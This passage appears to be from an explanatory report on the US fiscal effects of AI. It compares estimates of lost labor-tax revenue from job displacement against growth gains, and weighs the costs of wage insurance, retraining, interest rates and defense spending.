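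The late 1990s are the best evidence that a boom for investors can help the budget. Bove cites earlier Brookings research that found the internet boom raised annual revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP, mostly through capital gains taxes. That is more than the loss in RAND's worst case. But the extra revenue disappeared within a decade, and workers were still paying labor taxes throughout the boom. If AI pushed up share prices and investors sold, capital gains taxes could cover a temporary loss of labor taxes, but they couldn't reliably replace a permanent loss.

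### Why RAND's results look worse

Price and Suresh assume that a tenth of workers lose their jobs and calculate what happens to revenue, while the US growth models start with a more productive economy. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference.

Displacement doesn't always bring growth. If an insurer replaces 100 claims analysts with AI and processes the same number of claims, output hasn't risen. Output rises if the analysts go on to produce something else, or if the insurer uses AI to do work it couldn't afford before. In RAND's scenarios without new jobs, growth doesn't come from displaced workers producing something else.

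Dynan and colleagues include job losses in their third and fourth scenarios, but assume that the losses don't reduce GDP. In the third, other people work more or become more productive, and in the fourth, companies invest more to make up for the missing workers. Because of the assumption about GDP, debt is the same in the third scenario as in the second. They acknowledge that debt would fall less if nothing replaced the lost work.

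The assumption about taxes on displaced workers' old pay matters more. In the fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues apply the low capital tax rate only to the additional income from faster growth. They don't estimate how much tax the government loses when existing wages shift to capital income. They suggest the loss might be small if mainly low-paid workers lose their jobs. Wenger and colleagues expect AI to hit highly paid workers hardest, in which case the loss would be substantial.

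RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of the missing amount. If losing 10 percent of workers costs 1.3 percent of GDP, losing 6 percent costs about 0.8 percent. If the loss grew evenly to that level over 30 years, it would add about 12 percentage points of GDP to the debt, before interest. Debt in the fourth scenario would then be about 138 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 126 percent.

RAND's full revenue loss would raise debt more, by about 29 percentage points of GDP if the loss grew to 1.3 percent of GDP over 15 years and stayed there for another 15. That would erase about 60 percent of the improvement in the fourth scenario, but debt would still be about 20 points lower than in CBO's projection. In this combination, growth would more than offset the lost revenue, as long as the government spent nothing extra on displaced workers.

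The results also differ because the growth models don't include a general fall in prices. They therefore fit RAND's monopoly cases better than its at-cost cases.

Dynan and colleagues also set aside the risk that spending falls short of what the economy can produce. They note that this shortfall could become a lasting problem in their fourth scenario because wealthy capital owners save a large share of their income.

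### How much extra growth would cover the loss

For every $100 the economy would otherwise produce, a revenue loss of 1.3 percent of GDP is $1.30. If the government taxes each additional dollar at 20.6 percent, the average federal tax rate for all households, the economy has to produce about $6.30 more to replace that revenue. Reaching that level in 15 years would take an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

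The next table repeats the calculation for the other tax rates that Dynan and colleagues use. The last two columns add the cost of supporting the 17 million people displaced in RAND's scenarios. The two amounts per person come from Yale's May model: $5,500 a year, about what the government spends on each unemployed worker, and $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits.

| Tax rate on the extra income | Increase in GDP needed to replace lost revenue | Extra growth a year for 15 years | With $5,500 in support per person | With $42,000 in support per person |
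|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9% (top fifth of households) | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 20.6% (all households) | 6.3% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 15% (capital income) | 8.7% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |

These are rough calculations, not results from any of the models. They assume that prices don't fall and that displacement and growth both build up steadily.

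In Dynan and colleagues' first three scenarios, GDP would be about 7.5 percent larger after 15 years. That growth would cover the lost revenue at the two higher tax rates but fall a little short at 15 percent. Growth in the fourth scenario would cover it at all three rates. The growth CBO assumes from AI would replace revenue equal to only about 0.2 percent of GDP after ten years, and CBO's projections already include that revenue.

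Paying for generous support would require a productivity boom like that of the late 1990s. Reason (2026) puts productivity growth from 1995 to 2005 at about one percentage point a year above its long-run trend. A similar boom lasting 15 years would roughly cover the cost if the extra income went to households in general, but not if it went to capital owners.

If AI displaced a tenth of workers in five years, the economy would need to grow 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points a year faster over that period to replace the lost revenue. Companies can lay people off faster than they can build new businesses, so the government might lose revenue for several years even if growth eventually made up for it.

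Even if growth replaced the lost dollars, revenue would be a smaller share of the economy. If all the gains went to capital, an economy 8.7 percent larger would bring revenue back to its old dollar level, but revenue would be 15.8 percent of GDP, down from 17.2 percent. Growth taxed at 15 percent could not restore the old share, because that rate is below 17.2 percent. If the growth were taxed at 25.9 percent, restoring the share would require an economy about 15 percent larger, which would take an extra 0.9 points of growth a year for 15 years.

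If Congress keeps programs growing with the economy, as it mostly has, growth that goes to capital owners can't close the gap unless tax rates change.

### Support for displaced workers

In the Budget Lab at Yale's May model, if productivity surges and everyone stays in work, debt in 2035 is about 18 percentage points of GDP lower than in the baseline. If the labor force is smaller and each displaced worker receives $5,500 in support, that reduction shrinks by about eight points. Raising support to $42,000 shrinks it by another four.

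The first step costs more because it includes the loss of workers, who no longer produce anything or pay labor taxes. In this model, keeping people employed helps the budget more than keeping benefits low does.

Debt stays below the baseline in every version. In *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026), however, Budget Lab head Martha Gimbel says AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree." Gaudette and Moller report smaller gains from the same research. They say AI would reduce the 2035 deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP if it does not harm the labor market, and by 0.8 percent if it does.

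In Ieong and colleagues' least favorable scenario, relatively modest support nearly doubles the loss to public finances, from 15 percent to 28 percent.

Programs that help people find work cost much less than long-term income support. Elmendorf would start with training and job placement by reviving Trade Adjustment Assistance and opening it to people who lose their jobs for any reason. That would avoid having to prove what caused a layoff, a problem Bunn and Muresianu describe. According to The Center Square, the program received $633.6 million in fiscal 2021 and served 107,454 people, or about $5,900 per person. At that rate, helping 1.1 million displaced workers a year would cost about $6.5 billion.

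The same program offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. For up to two years, it paid half the difference between a person's old and new wages. A paralegal whose pay fell from $60,000 to $50,000 would get $5,000 a year. If 1.1 million people a year qualified with a similar pay cut and each collected for the full two years, the program would cost about $11 billion a year.

Wage insurance could pay back some of its cost, because people receive it only if they take a job. The government collects about $11,450 a year in labor taxes on a $50,000 salary, more than twice the payment to the paralegal. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that eligibility for wage insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. But some recipients would have found work anyway, so not all the tax on their new pay is a gain for the government.

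None of this helps much if there are no jobs to take. For that case, Dynan and colleagues discuss subsidies for private employers, public jobs in child and elder care, and earlier eligibility for Social Security and Medicare. Earlier retirement would open up jobs for displaced workers, but it would raise spending on retirees and reverse years of policy meant to keep people working longer. With mass job losses, many families would also lose their employer's health insurance, which would increase pressure for public coverage.

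In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner recommend starting wage insurance and better training on a small scale now. The government could then expand programs that already worked instead of setting up new ones during a crisis.

### Interest rates, longer lives and defense

Faster growth usually raises interest rates, because companies borrow more to invest and people expect higher incomes. CBO assumes rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. With federal debt at about 101 percent of GDP, a half-point increase in rates would eventually raise the government's annual interest costs by about 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $150 billion given the size of the economy in fiscal 2025.

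Half a percentage point of faster GDP growth shrinks the same debt by about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, which nearly cancels the effect of higher interest rates in the long run. The government gains at first because it pays the higher rates only when it replaces maturing bonds. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario would be another 12 percentage points lower by 2056. Foreign investors could hold rates down by lending more to the United States, while heavy borrowing for data centers and power plants could push them up.

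Harris and colleagues find that an AI boom would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. That estimate excludes five effects, including higher interest costs, that could offset more than half of the budget gains. They also describe the cut as about five percentage points by 2036. Both figures could be right if the deficit would otherwise have grown to nearly 7 percent of GDP by then. Bove puts the cut at $2.2 trillion before the five effects and $1 trillion or less after them.

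Bove estimates that AI could add around $60 billion to annual interest costs by 2036. It could also add more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade if the United States and its rivals competed to build AI weapons. Bove also estimates that better medical care could mean 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. Using Yale's figure of $42,000 a year in retirement benefits per person, they would cost about $126 billion a year.

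Together, these three effects come to roughly $220 billion a year, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion. Most of the lost gains must therefore come from the other two effects, which are fewer people working (about 6 million fewer in 2036 in the most disruptive scenario) and more income going to capital. That breakdown is an inference from Bove's figures, but it suggests that weaker labor income is also the main risk to the budget in Harris and colleagues' model, even though they start from a boom and RAND starts from job losses.

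AI could also lower some government costs. Bove reports that administration accounts for a quarter of spending in health programs, and AI could do part of that work. Gaudette and Moller think AI could catch improper payments before they go out and help the Internal Revenue Service choose which tax returns to audit. Agencies would first have to pay for better data, staff training and human oversight, and mistakes could delay benefits for people who qualify.
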